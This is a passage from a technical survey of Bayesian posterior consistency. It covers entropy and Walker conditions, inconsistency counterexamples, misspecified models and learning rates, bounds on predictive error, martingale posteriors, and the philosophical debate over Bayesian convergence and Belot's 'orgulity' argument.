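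- the prior probability outside Fₙ is at most c₁e^(−c₂n), for some positive constants c₁ and c₂, and
- the logarithm of the number of upper brackets needed to cover Fₙ, called its entropy, is at most cn.

With δ = ε²/16 and c = ε²/5, for example, the conditions on Fₙ and KL support together guarantee Hellinger consistency. The proof replaces the likelihood of each density in Fₙ with that of its bracket. For a bracket far from the truth, this likelihood is exponentially small except on an event of exponentially small probability. The number of brackets grows too slowly to offset this. The densities outside Fₙ have too little prior probability to affect the result.

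In the counterexample, level N contains on the order of 4^(N²)/N densities, and a bracket can cover only those that nearly coincide. The entropy condition therefore limits Fₙ to levels up to about √n. The remaining levels together have prior probability of order 1/√n, which is not exponentially small.

Walker (2004), in *New Approaches to Bayesian Consistency*, replaces the sets Fₙ with a condition on the prior alone. Cover all densities at more than a given Hellinger distance from the truth by disjoint sets A₁, A₂, …, each inside a small Hellinger ball. With KL support, the posterior is Hellinger consistent if

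√Π(A₁) + √Π(A₂) + √Π(A₃) + … is finite

for balls of every size. Let Lⱼ be the integral of Rₙ over Aⱼ. Its square root starts at √Π(Aⱼ), and each observation multiplies its expected value by at most 1 − γ, for some γ > 0, because every forecast based on Aⱼ alone is far from the truth. So the expected sum of these square roots is at most (1 − γ)ⁿ times the sum above. Since a posterior probability never exceeds its own square root, this also controls the posterior probability of all the sets together. In the counterexample, the square roots of the level weights are 0.55/N, and even their sum is infinite.

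The difference between the two approaches is large for Pólya trees, which are tail-free priors built by repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1. At level k, the share of an interval's probability that goes to its left half has a Beta(aₖ, aₖ) distribution, so a large aₖ keeps the share close to one half. The example by Barron and colleagues uses aₖ = 8ᵏ, which is about 1.07 billion at level 10 and gives the share a standard deviation of 0.00001. Walker's condition allows aₖ = k^(3+q) for any q > 0. With q = 0.1, aₖ is 1,259 at level 10 and the standard deviation is 0.01. This weaker condition allows densities drawn from the prior to have much more fine detail.

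### How artificial a failure has to be

All of these conditions are sufficient, so a prior that violates them may still be consistent. In β-bounded models, Hellinger consistency can fail despite KL support only if the prior and likelihood match in the way Bariletto and Walker identified. A model is β-bounded if the posterior probability of densities with Rₙ > e^(βn) tends to zero with probability one. This holds, for instance, if no density in the model ever exceeds the true one by more than a factor of e^β.

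In such a model, inconsistency requires an α between 0 and β and a δ > 0 with the following property. With positive probability, the posterior probability of the densities with

e^(αn) ≤ Rₙ ≤ e^(βn)

exceeds δ for infinitely many n. Halving this range repeatedly leads to a value γ such that, in arbitrarily narrow ranges around it, densities with Rₙ ≈ e^(γn) keep a substantial share of the posterior at infinitely many sample sizes. In Barron's example, γ is log 2.

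The posterior's denominator, the integral of Rₙ over the prior, has expected value 1, so it cannot keep growing exponentially, and KL support prevents it from shrinking exponentially. A set of densities with a likelihood ratio of e^(γn) can therefore keep a lasting share of the posterior only if its prior probability is near e^(−γn). No prior can give such densities much more probability than that, and inconsistency requires the prior to give them nearly that much.

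Knowing a family that contains the true density can be enough to reach the ceiling, although Bariletto and Walker suppose that this takes precise knowledge of the density itself. A variation on the counterexample shows this. Let half of the prior lie on normal densities with mean μ and variance 1 + θ, where μ is standard normal and θ again has a prior density proportional to e^(−1/θ). For the other half, draw μ in the same way, divide the normal density with mean μ and variance 1 into 2N² cells of equal probability, double the density on a random half of the cells, and set it to zero on the rest. If the true density is normal with variance 1, the smooth half contributes roughly exp(−1.2 n^(1/3)) and the jagged half contributes at least a multiple of n^(−3/2), so the jagged half outweighs the smooth half whatever the true mean. This prior is still highly contrived, but constructing it does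 not require knowing the true mean.

For models with finitely many parameters, *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* gives a simpler condition. The paper assumes that the parameter set is closed and that two parameters are close exactly when their densities are close in Hellinger distance. The model is sequentially identifiable at θ₀ if every sequence of parameters whose distributions converge weakly to that of θ₀ converges to θ₀. If θ₀ is also in the KL support, the posterior is consistent at θ₀. This is because the posterior concentrates in every weak neighbourhood of the true distribution, by Schwartz's theorem, and sequential identifiability ensures that a small enough weak neighbourhood contains no parameters far from θ₀.

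In an example of Schwartz's, the posterior converges to the true distribution but not to the true parameter. The data are uniform on (0, 1) if θ = 1 and uniform on (0, 2/θ) if 1 < θ < 2. If θ = 1 is true and the prior is uniform, the posterior density after n observations is proportional to θⁿ. Its mean is 1.98 after 100 observations and tends to 2, because parameters near 2 give almost the same distribution as θ = 1. The 2025 paper's assumption about distances excludes this example. Giving θ = 1 positive prior probability also solves the problem.

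Under the paper's assumptions, if densities converge to the true density weakly but not in Hellinger distance, they must cross it more and more often. The proof requires the regions where one density exceeds the other to be open, as they are for continuous densities. Two different mixtures of K normal densities can cross only a limited number of times, so the posterior is consistent at every such mixture in the KL support.

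The paper also constructs a one-parameter model that does oscillate, with density proportional to 1 + cos(θx) between 0 and 1 for θ ≥ 0. With a large enough θ, the peaks can fall almost exactly on all n observations, so the maximum likelihood estimate grows without bound, whatever the true θ. The posterior is nevertheless consistent at every θ > 0 for any prior with full support. Consistency at θ = 0, the uniform density, needs an extra condition, because the model approaches that density again as θ goes to infinity. A prior density that falls at least as fast as θ^(−1−a) for some a > 0 is sufficient. Walker's condition requires the prior density to fall slightly faster than 1/θ², and the entropy approach requires tails thinner than any power of θ. A half-Cauchy prior falls like 1/θ², so it satisfies only the condition specific to this model.

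### When no hypothesis is true

If the true distribution is neither in the model nor arbitrarily close to it, the log odds between two hypotheses still grow in proportion to n, at a rate equal to the difference between their KL divergences from the truth. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain regularity conditions the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence. If several hypotheses tie for the smallest divergence, the posterior need not converge to any fixed distribution over them. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the concentration result to models with infinitely many parameters, using conditions on entropy and prior mass.

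Bunke and Milhaud (1998), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes Estimates Under Possibly Incorrect Models*, analyse an example with normal distributions. In one version, the data have mean 0 and variance 3, while the model's distributions have mean θ and variance 1 + θ². The hypotheses closest to the true distribution are θ = 1 and θ = −1, both with variance 2. The odds of +1 against −1 are the exponential of the sum of the observations. After 100 observations, this sum typically has magnitude about 17, which gives odds of more than 20 million to 1 for one of the two values. As in Diaconis and Freedman's location example, the posterior keeps switching between them. Its mean repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to every value between −1 and 1. An even mixture of the two hypotheses would have the correct mean and variance, but the posterior rarely gives them nearly equal weight.

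The posterior can also fail to concentrate on the hypotheses closest in KL divergence to the true distribution when the model is too rich. Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, prove this for classifiers, which are rules that predict a label of 0 or 1 from an input. To apply Bayes' rule, they turn the classifiers into probability models in a common way: they assume each classifier has an unknown error rate that is the same for every input. The prior on the kth classifier falls only slightly faster than 1/k.

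In one case of their construction, the best classifier is wrong 20% of the time, and 70% of the examples are hard. Each of infinitely many other classifiers is always right on easy examples and right half the time, at random, on hard ones, so it is wrong 35% of the time overall. Given m examples, one of roughly the first 2^(0.7m) of these classifiers will have labeled every hard example correctly by chance. Its low prior probability lowers its log posterior weight by about 0.7m bits, but it fits the labels perfectly. The best classifier's errors lower its own weight by 0.722m bits. The lucky classifier is therefore ahead by 0.022m bits, or 22 bits after 1,000 examples, ignoring terms that grow more slowly than m. With more data it will start to make mistakes, but by then another of these classifiers will have fit all the labels by chance.

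The most probable classifier thus stays at an error rate of 35% for all large samples. Full Bayesian prediction, which averages over classifiers, can also fail. Grünwald and Langford construct problems in which its error rate stays close to 26% while the best classifier's is 20%. They also prove that if the best classifier's error rate is μ, the long-run average error of Bayesian prediction is at most the entropy, in bits, of a coin with bias μ. For μ = 1%, this bound is about 8%.

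Another method does better using the same prior on classifiers. It adds a penalty to each classifier's observed error rate and chooses the classifier with the smallest total. The penalty is the square root of (log 1/P(c) + log m)/(2m), where P(c) is the classifier's prior probability. For large m, the lucky classifier's total is about 0.49, while the best classifier's tends to 0.20. Grünwald and Langford prove that this method always approaches the lowest available error rate. They also note that the ordinary posterior concentrates on the best classifier if the set of classifiers is simple enough, for example if its VC dimension is finite, meaning that there is a limit to how many inputs the classifiers can label in every possible way.

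Raising the likelihood to a power λ below 1, called a learning rate, reduces how much posterior weight a density gains by fitting the data by chance, and would make the posterior consistent in Barron's counterexample. With λ = 1/2, the expected value of √Rₙ(p) under the truth is (1 − h)ⁿ, where h is half the squared Hellinger distance between p and the truth. The numerator therefore shrinks exponentially without any tests or entropy condition, so KL support is enough for Hellinger consistency.

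When no hypothesis is true, a fixed learning rate only reduces the problem. In the classifier construction with a best error rate of 20%, the most probable classifier can have an error rate of up to 36% under ordinary updating, about 25% with λ = 1/2, and about 21% with λ = 1/10. Grünwald later proposed SafeBayes, which chooses λ by how well the resulting posteriors predict each next observation. In 2017, he and Thijs van Ommen tested it on linear regressions that wrongly assumed constant noise. The ordinary posterior moved to ever more complicated models as data accumulated, while SafeBayes chose small learning rates and predicted much better.

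## Convergence of the predictive distribution

Forecasting the next observation is easier than identifying the hypothesis that generates the data, because different hypotheses can give the same forecast. When each observation is normal with mean a + b, the posterior doesn't converge to the true values of a and b separately, but it does converge to their true sum, and the forecast depends only on that sum. In Schwartz's example with uniform distributions, the posterior moves away from the true parameter, but the forecasts still converge to the true distribution.

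If a posterior concentrates on distributions close to the true one, its predictive distribution is also close to the truth, because it is the average of those distributions over the posterior. For example, if 99% of the posterior mass lies within total variation distance 0.02 of the true distribution, the predictive distribution is within 0.03 of it.

Doob's theorem extends easily to forecasts. For any event A, let g(θ) be the probability of A under θ. The posterior mean of g is the forecast probability of A, so the first part of the theorem shows that this forecast converges to the true probability for almost every true θ under the prior. This does not require identifiability, because the infinite data sequence determines the probability of A, as the limiting share of observations in A, even if it does not determine θ.

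*On Bayesian Estimation of Densities and Sampling Distributions* (Nogales, 2020) extends this to whole distributions. If the hypotheses have densities and Doob's conditions hold, the predictive density converges to the true density at almost every outcome, again for almost every true distribution. The expected total variation distance between the predictive and true distributions, averaged over the prior, tends to zero.

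Nogales also states that the predictive distribution minimises the expected squared total variation distance, but this is not true in general. Suppose a die always shows the same face, which is 1 with prior probability 1/2 and 2 or 3 with probability 1/4 each. Before the first throw, the expected squared distance from the truth is 0.406 for the predictive distribution (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and 0.400 for the forecast (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The predictive distribution is optimal if we measure error by KL divergence. Aslan (2006) reports in *Asymptotically Minimax Bayes Predictive Densities* that John Aitchison showed that, for a given prior, the predictive distribution has a smaller expected KL error than any forecast that plugs in a single estimate of the parameter.

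### A bound on the total error

KL divergence also leads to a guarantee for a fixed true distribution, which Martin and Hong (2012) prove in *On convergence rates of Bayesian predictive densities and posterior distributions* using calculations that Barron published in 1987. The error of a forecast is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the forecast. If the error is 0.005 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the forecast probability of every event is within 0.05 of the true one.

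The proof starts from the probability m that a Bayesian assigns to the whole data set, averaged over the prior. This probability factors into one-step forecasts:

m(X₁, …, Xₙ) = f₁(X₁) × f₂(X₂) × … × fₙ(Xₙ),

where fᵢ is the forecast for observation i, given the i − 1 observations before it. With a uniform prior on a coin, the sequence heads, heads, tails has the probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, which is also the integral of θ²(1 − θ) from 0 to 1.

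Let p₀ be the true density. The log of the ratio of the true density of the data to m is a sum with one term, log [p₀(Xᵢ)/fᵢ(Xᵢ)], for each observation. Given the earlier observations, the expected value of this term is the KL error of fᵢ. The expected errors of the n forecasts therefore add up to the KL divergence from the true distribution of the whole data set to m, a result known as the chain rule for KL divergence.

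It remains to bound that divergence. Let K be the set of hypotheses whose KL divergence from the truth is at most ε², and Π(K) its prior probability. Dropping all other hypotheses from the average can only make m smaller, so

m ≥ Π(K) × m_K,

where m_K is the average over K alone. Each hypothesis in K has a divergence of at most nε² for n independent observations. KL divergence is convex, so the divergence to the average m_K is also at most nε². The factor Π(K) adds log(1/Π(K)), and the result is

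total expected error of the first n forecasts ≤ nε² + log(1/Π(K)).

This bound holds for every n and every ε. For a coin with θ = 0.7, a uniform prior, n = 100 and ε² = 0.005, K is the interval from 0.653 to 0.744, which has prior probability 0.091. The bound is therefore 0.5 + 2.4 = 2.9 nats, and the actual total is about 1.7 nats.

If the truth is in the KL support of the prior, Π(K) is positive for every ε > 0. Dividing the bound by n shows that the average expected error tends to zero, since log(1/Π(K))/n vanishes and ε can be as small as we like. The speed depends only on how much prior mass lies near the truth. Martin and Hong point out that the bound needs no entropy condition on the rest of the model, so a complicated model cannot slow this kind of convergence.

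### A truth with positive prior probability

If the true hypothesis has prior probability w, we can set ε = 0. The total expected error over all forecasts is then at most log(1/w), which is 6.9 nats for 1,000 equally probable hypotheses. Treating a coin with θ = 0.7 as fair gives an expected error of 0.082 nats per forecast, so fewer than 84 forecasts can have an expected error at least that large.

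Because the sum is finite, the expected forecast error tends to zero. But the bound does not determine when errors occur. A hypothesis that differs from the truth only in the probability it assigns to a rare outcome can cause an error long after the forecasts have become accurate in most respects.

The log(1/w) bound does not require i.i.d. data. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* applies it to a prior that gives every computable distribution of infinite sequences a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that distribution. If the shortest program for the true distribution has 1,000 bits, the total expected error is at most 693 nats. No computer can calculate the forecasts exactly, so the example is of theoretical interest only.

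The total error on a particular data sequence can exceed its expected value, but by Markov's inequality, the probability that it exceeds ten times log(1/w) is at most 10%. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) proves tighter bounds of this type.

### The coin on every sequence

A related guarantee does not require a true distribution. The log loss of a forecast is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. For any hypothesis with prior weight w, m is at least w times the probability of the data under that hypothesis, so the Bayesian's total log loss exceeds the hypothesis's by at most log(1/w) on every sequence. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) remarks that this takes some time to absorb, because the constant depends only on the prior weight, not on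 the process that generates the data.

No single coin has positive weight under a uniform prior, but a direct calculation gives a similar result. The Bayesian's probability for a particular sequence with k heads in n tosses is

k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)! = 1/[(n + 1) × C(n, k)],

where C(n, k) is the number of sequences with k heads. The coin that fits the sequence best has θ = k/n. The ratio of its probability for the sequence to the Bayesian's is therefore n + 1 times

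C(n, k)(k/n)ᵏ(1 − k/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

This last expression is the probability that the best coin lands heads exactly k times, so it is at most 1. The Bayesian's total log loss thus exceeds that of the best fixed coin by at most log(n + 1), whatever the sequence.

For 100 tosses, the Bayesian's loss exceeds the best coin's by at most log 101 = 4.6 nats, and reaches that limit only if all tosses land the same way. With 70 heads, the best coin's loss is 61.1 nats and the Bayesian's is 63.3. The best coin has an advantage in this comparison because it can only be chosen after seeing the tosses. The largest possible excess per toss falls from 0.046 nats after 100 tosses to 0.007 after 1,000.

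### The average over time and the forecast at a chosen time

Someone forecasting the next observation after seeing 100 cares about the error of that forecast, but the bound controls only the total error across forecasts. If the average expected error tends to zero, the share of forecasts with an expected error above any fixed positive size also tends to zero. This convergence of the average, called Cesàro convergence, allows exceptions at arbitrarily large n. The exceptions can even come in long runs, provided the runs make up a vanishing share of all forecasts. Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008) write in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* that the gaps between exceptions must grow without limit, but this does not follow from convergence of the average.

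Aslan shows that in a smooth model with p parameters, the expected error of the forecast after n observations is p/(2n), plus terms of order 1/n². The leading term is the same for every twice differentiable prior density that is positive everywhere. For the coin, this term is 0.005 after 100 tosses. The sum of these errors grows like (p/2) log n.

No such general formula exists for models with infinitely many parameters. Martin and Hong cite Walker's view, which is an expectation and not a theorem, that a prior would have to be rather strange for the averages to converge at some rate while the latest predictive distribution did not.

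Averaging the n forecasts made so far into a single forecast gives a guarantee at a chosen n. By convexity, the expected error of the averaged forecast is at most the average of the individual forecasts' expected errors. For the coin with θ = 0.7, this bound is 0.017 after 100 tosses. The ordinary forecast has a lower expected error, 0.005, because the average includes forecasts made after only a few tosses. Machine learning researchers have used such averages under several names, but *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) calls them unnatural for a Bayesian, since they give weight to forecasts based on only part of the data.

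A forecaster with a good total score can also make avoidable errors for a long period. Van Erven and colleagues forecast the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray* character by character, using one model that conditions on the preceding character and another that conditions on the preceding two. The simpler model has fewer parameters to learn, so it predicts better for about the first 100,000 characters and gains a lead of about 40,000 bits. After that the richer model predicts better. A Bayesian mixture weights the two models by their total performance so far, so it continues to favor the simpler one until the richer one has made up the whole deficit, at about 310,000 characters.

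For these 210,000 characters, the mixture's forecasts are worse than the richer model's by about 0.19 bits per character. Yet with equal prior weights, the mixture's total loss is never more than one bit above the lower of the two models' total losses. A prior over sequences of models reduces the delay by allowing a switch from one model to another at any sample size. The text is not i.i.d., but the paper argues that the same delay slows Bayesian forecasts for i.i.d. data when the best number of histogram bins grows with the sample.

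### Truths outside the KL support and changing distributions

If the truth is outside the KL support, Π(K) is zero for small ε, and the bound no longer implies that the average error goes to zero. In Freedman and Diaconis's mixture of a stick-breaking prior and a point mass at φ, the divergence from the truth to φ is 0.52 and φ has prior probability one half, so the bound on the average error is 0.52 + 0.69/n. Because the posterior converges to φ, the forecasts' error stays close to 0.52.

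If every hypothesis has infinite divergence from the truth, the bound is infinite for all ε. For example, under a Dirichlet process prior with concentration 1 and a continuous prior guess H, the forecast after n different observations gives probability n/(n + 1) to exact repeats of earlier values. If H is the true distribution, no repeats occur, and the KL error of the forecast is log(n + 1), which is 6.9 nats after 1,000 observations and grows without limit. The forecasts still converge weakly to the truth, so they are useful for estimating the probabilities of intervals but not the density at a point.

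Forecasts can converge in KL divergence even when the bound is infinite. For example, when each observation is the answer to a randomly chosen yes-or-no question, any list with a wrong answer has infinite divergence from the true list. The forecasts still converge, but very slowly.

The bound on the expected error also assumes that the next observation comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. Suppose a coin lands heads 700 times in 1,000 tosses, and a fair coin then replaces it and lands heads 500 times in the next 1,000. The guarantee for every sequence still holds, so the uniform-prior Bayesian loses at most log 2,001 ≈ 7.6 nats more than the best fixed coin. But the best fixed coin has θ = 0.6, which is wrong in both halves, and it loses 42 nats more than a forecaster who knew about the replacement.

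### Good forecasts from a posterior on the wrong densities

The predictive distribution can converge to the true distribution even when the posterior is inconsistent in Hellinger distance. In the counterexample of Barron and colleagues, posterior mass moves to jagged densities far from the true uniform density. The predictive density averages over many of these densities, and because their jags are in different places, the average can still be close to uniform.

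With 20,000 cells, each density equals 2 on half of the cells and 0 on the rest. If 100 observations fall in 100 different cells, only the densities that equal 2 on all of those cells keep positive posterior probability. On any other cell, a fraction 9,900/19,900 of these densities equal 2, so their average there is 0.995. The observed cells cover only 0.5% of the interval, so the averaged density is almost uniform. Its Hellinger distance from the true density is 0.03 and its KL error is 0.0015, although every density in the average is far from the true one.

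Walker proves that, under KL support alone, the Hellinger distance between forecast and truth, averaged over the first N forecasts, tends to zero with probability one. For the averaged KL error, Martin and Hong's bound gives convergence in expectation. Walker proves convergence with probability one under an extra condition that limits how much the logarithm of the forecast's likelihood ratio varies. This condition holds, for example, for a prior on histograms if the expected number of bins is finite, the bin weights have a uniform prior and the true density is bounded.

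Someone who only wants to forecast could therefore ignore the failure in this counterexample, but it matters for learning the shape of the density. A draw from the posterior would have thousands of spikes, and the posterior would give almost no probability to the density being smooth.

### Starting from the forecasts

Some statisticians now specify the predictive distributions directly and derive a posterior from them. *Martingale posterior distributions* (Fong, Holmes and Walker, 2021) justifies this approach using Doob's theorem. If we knew the infinite data sequence, we would know the parameter, so uncertainty about the parameter is uncertainty about the observations we have not seen.

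Suppose a coin has landed heads 7 times in 10 tosses. Under a uniform prior, the next toss lands heads with probability 8/12. We can simulate that toss, update the forecast as if the result were real, simulate the next toss, and continue. This is the same as drawing from an urn with 8 balls for heads and 4 for tails, and returning each ball with another of the same kind. The share of heads converges to a limit that differs from run to run. Over many runs, these limits follow the Beta(8, 4) distribution, which is the posterior.

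Fong and colleagues keep this simulation, which they call predictive resampling, but allow forecasting rules that no prior produces. The distribution of the resulting limits is the martingale posterior. They require that, given the data so far, every future observation has the same distribution as the next one. The forecast probability of each event is then a martingale, so it converges, and its expected limit equals the current forecast. Their condition is weaker than exchangeability, the usual Bayesian assumption that the order of the observations does not affect their joint probability. *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) notes that with exchangeable data and the matching forecasts, the martingale posterior is the ordinary posterior. *TabMGP* (2025) takes its forecasts from TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data. It requires only that the forecasts converge,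 and it calls the name "martingale posterior" something of a misnomer.

The simplest rule gives each past observation an equal chance of being the next value. It leads to the Bayesian bootstrap, which Donald Rubin introduced in 1981, but gives probability zero to any new value. Fong and colleagues therefore also use a smooth rule that starts from an initial density and shifts it towards each observation. They choose how widely each observation affects the density to minimise the total log loss of the one-step forecasts. Because the order of the data affects the result, they average over ten random orders.

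On 82 measured galaxy velocities, their method produced 1,000 draws in 2 seconds. A Dirichlet process mixture took 25 seconds with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard simulation method whose successive draws are dependent. The two methods gave similar densities, but the first favoured four peaks and the second five.

Speed is also a main attraction of recent work on regression. *Martingale posteriors for flexible regression via recursive least squares* (2026) simulates many independent continuations of the data in parallel, stopping each when the data set reaches ten times its original size. Stopping early leaves out some uncertainty. For the coin with 7 heads in 10 tosses, if the simulation stops at 100 total tosses, the variance of the simulated posterior means is 12% smaller than the variance of the true posterior. *Martingale Posterior Cox Processes* (2026) extends the approach to the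 timing or location of random events.

Constructing a martingale posterior for regression also requires choosing a distribution for the inputs, because future inputs must be simulated along with the outputs. Under standard assumptions, an ordinary posterior for the regression coefficients does not depend on the input distribution. *On the design distribution for predictive Bayesian regression* (2026) examines how a martingale posterior can depend on it, particularly with many inputs, and constructs one that partly avoids this dependence.

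*Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026), a paper on directional data, describes martingale posteriors as "prior-free", in the sense that they require no prior on the parameter. But the forecasting rule takes over the prior's role, and the martingale condition does not guarantee that the forecasts respond to the data. For example, a rule that always gives heads a probability of one half satisfies the condition, but its martingale posterior puts probability one on the coin being fair, even after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses.

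The simulated forecasts converge with probability one under the forecaster's own rule, just as the consistency in Doob's theorem holds with probability one under the Bayesian's own prior. The forecasts may still be wrong about the process that generates the real data. *Bagged Martingale Posteriors* (2026) allows the forecaster's rule to differ from that process, and tries to correct the resulting statements of uncertainty by combining results from resampled versions of the data.

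## Whether a guarantee with prior probability one gives reason for confidence

Leonard Savage, a founder of modern subjective Bayesianism, used convergence results in 1954 to answer the charge that Bayesian statistics rests on personal opinion. According to Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018), in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Savage understood objectivity as agreement about the truth that arises from shared evidence. One can turn this defence into an argument that the choice of prior is harmless:

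1. A coherent Bayesian, whose beliefs obey the probability axioms and who updates by Bayes' rule, is certain to converge to the truth.
2. This certainty is a reason to expect convergence.
3. People with different priors will therefore end in agreement.

If "certain" describes the Bayesian's own belief, the first premise is a theorem with two conditions. Doob's martingale argument shows that, with prior probability one, the posterior probability of any hypothesis about an infinite sequence of observations tends to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false. The first condition, which Huttegger (2015) points out in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, is that the complete sequence must settle whether the hypothesis is true. For example, if the data depend only on a + b, Bayesians are not certain to learn the value of a. The second condition is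 countable additivity, which requires that the probability that one of countably many incompatible events occurs equals the sum of their probabilities. Bruno de Finetti, another founder of subjective Bayesianism, denied that rational beliefs must satisfy it.

### Certainty that comes from the prior

Clark Glymour in 1980 and John Earman in 1992 objected to the second premise. As *Deterministic Convergence and Strong Regularity* summarises their complaint, the theorems show only how Bayesians believe their opinions will behave, not how they actually will. The exceptions have probability zero under the same prior whose reliability is in question.

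Suppose Ann and Ben have different priors for the probability θ that a coin lands heads. Ann gives positive probability to every rational number from 0 to 1, including the endpoints, and these probabilities sum to one. Ben has a uniform prior, which gives the rationals a total probability of zero. Ann is therefore certain that θ is rational, Ben is certain that it is irrational, and no number of tosses will change either opinion. By the theorem, each is certain of converging to the truth about whether θ is rational, but one of them must be wrong.

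An outsider therefore cannot use the theorem to decide whom to trust. It does not give Ann new evidence either, since it only derives her confidence from the prior she already holds. Ann may reason from that prior, since all reasoning starts from existing beliefs, but her confidence in convergence is then only as well founded as the prior, and she cannot use it to show that her choice of prior was harmless.

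Cosma Shalizi's online notebook *Frequentist Consistency of Bayesian Procedures* (2008) calls the Bayesian's subjective certainty "not as reassuring as one might wish". It adds that proofs of convergence under the true distribution usually need assumptions under which non-Bayesian methods also converge.

The circularity objection does not affect consistency proofs that cover every possible truth. Ann and Ben can know, without trusting either prior, that they will both find θ to any desired accuracy, because both priors have full support and a coin's posterior is consistent at every point in the support.

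### Certain success and typical failure

In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) argues that the Bayesian's certainty is a form of arrogance (an old word for which is "orgulity"). In the main example, an observer sees an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and must judge whether the sequence has a certain property, such as being periodic. The sequences with the property form a countable set R. Every finite string of digits begins some sequence in R and some sequence outside R, so no finite amount of data settles the question.

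Belot's lenient standard of success requires only that the posterior probability of R eventually stay at or above one half if the sequence is in R, and below one half if it is not. A prior is open-minded about R if, after any finite data, some continuation would bring the probability of R to at least one half and another would bring it below one half.

For example, let R contain the sequences with only finitely many ones. Half of the prior describes tosses of a fair coin. The other half draws a number k from 0, 1, 2, … with probability 2^(−k−1), places the last one at position k, and fills the earlier positions by fair tosses. (If k = 0, there are no ones.) If the latest one among the first n digits is at position j ≥ 1, the posterior odds in favour of R are

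2^(n−2j) + 2^(−n−1).

The odds favour R once n reaches 2j, but each new 1 in the sequence turns them against R again. Suppose the 1s are at positions 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on. After 15 digits, the odds are 128 to 1 in favour of R. The 1 at position 16 makes them about 44,000 to 1 against R. After 63 digits they are 2 billion to 1 in favour, and the next digit reverses them. The observer never settles on an answer, but the prior gives this sequence probability zero.

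Belot proves that an open-minded prior fails in this way on all sequences outside a meagre set. For each number m, the set of sequences on which the posterior probability of R crosses one half at least m times is open, because the m crossings happen within finitely many digits. It is also dense, because any finite string has a continuation that produces m crossings. Its complement is therefore nowhere dense. Every sequence with only finitely many crossings lies in one of these countably many complements, so such sequences form a meagre set.

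Someone whose prior is not open-minded settles on an answer for good after some finite string, and that answer is wrong for some of the continuations. Belot concedes that non-Bayesian methods face the same difficulty, but objects that a Bayesian who knows this must still assign probability zero to failure. Shifting some of the prior onto the sequences where it fails only creates new failures on other sequences. Belot concludes that Bayesianism is at fault for "forbidding a reasonable epistemological modesty".

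Belot's other example applies to every prior. A forecaster announces a probability of snow each day, and we compare the average forecast with the share of snowy days, separately for forecasts of at least 50% and forecasts below 50%. Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that Bayesian forecasters are certain that these figures will match in the long run. But suppose it snows exactly on the days when the forecast is below 50%. If the forecaster treats the days as coin tosses with a uniform prior, dry and snowy days alternate, and the forecast is exactly 50% before every dry day and slightly lower before every snowy one. Belot shows that every Bayesian forecaster is miscalibrated on all sequences outside a meagre set.

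For i.i.d. data, Belot relies on Freedman's category theorems for the infinite die, which show that typical priors are inconsistent at typical truths. The complaint is weaker here because some priors, such as the stick-breaking prior, are consistent at every truth, and a Bayesian can choose one of them.

### Replies to Belot

Some critics reply that a set's being topologically large does not determine what probability it should have. Cisewski and colleagues point out that the sequences in which the share of heads converges to one half form a meagre set, although a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability one. Outside a meagre set, the share of heads swings forever between values arbitrarily close to 0 and 1. Such swings occur if blocks of heads and tails alternate, with the second block twice as long as everything before it, the third three times as long, and so on. Someone who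 gave every meagre set probability zero would have to be certain of such swings and remain certain whatever data they saw.

Huttegger also argues that topology, as a theory of closeness, does not constrain rational belief, and that open-mindedness about a set R is less attractive than it sounds. For example, Ann's prior makes her certain, after one head and one tail, that the tosses will never become all heads or all tails, because she has ruled out θ = 0 and θ = 1. This seems reasonable, although she has made up her mind about an infinite sequence after two tosses. No prior can be open-minded about every set, since at most countably many individual sequences can have positive probability.

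Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, think that this criticism of the topological standard misses Belot's point, because Belot only has to permit doubt about convergence, not require it. They compare his argument with de Finetti's example of a fair lottery with one ticket for every integer. Countable additivity rules this lottery out, because the tickets' equal probabilities would add up to infinity if positive and to zero if zero, but never to one. To object to countable additivity, de Finetti needed only the premise that a person may reasonably regard such a lottery as fair. Nielsen and Stewart concede that a convincing version of Belot's argument still needs to explain why confidence should follow topological size, and they have some sympathy with those who deny that it should.

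Their own answer to Belot develops a proposal in Elga (2015), *Bayesian humility*, to drop countable additivity. Elga's example uses two coins. The first behaves like a coin with a 10% chance of heads for any finite number of tosses, but its long-run share of heads is certain to be 90%. The second has the two percentages swapped. This is coherent without countable additivity, because the chance of heads can be certain to change at some toss even though the probability that it changes at any particular toss is zero. An observer who gives each coin a prior probability of one half, and has seen 10% heads for a long time, is confident that the long-run share will be 90%. If the share stays near 10% forever, the observer converges to the wrong answer. Belot's argument still applies to Bayesians who insist on countable additivity.

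Cisewski and colleagues answer that Elga's observer is not humble. At every finite stage, the observer is certain that the change has not yet happened, and so never expects to see the misleading data. They grant that posteriors do fail to converge under some other finitely additive priors. For example, if both coins look fair until the change, the odds between them stay even forever. But they consider such priors unreasonable, because anyone who holds one knows in advance that they will not learn from the data which coin they have. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) adds that calling beliefs "modest" is problematic when they give positive probability to being deceived.

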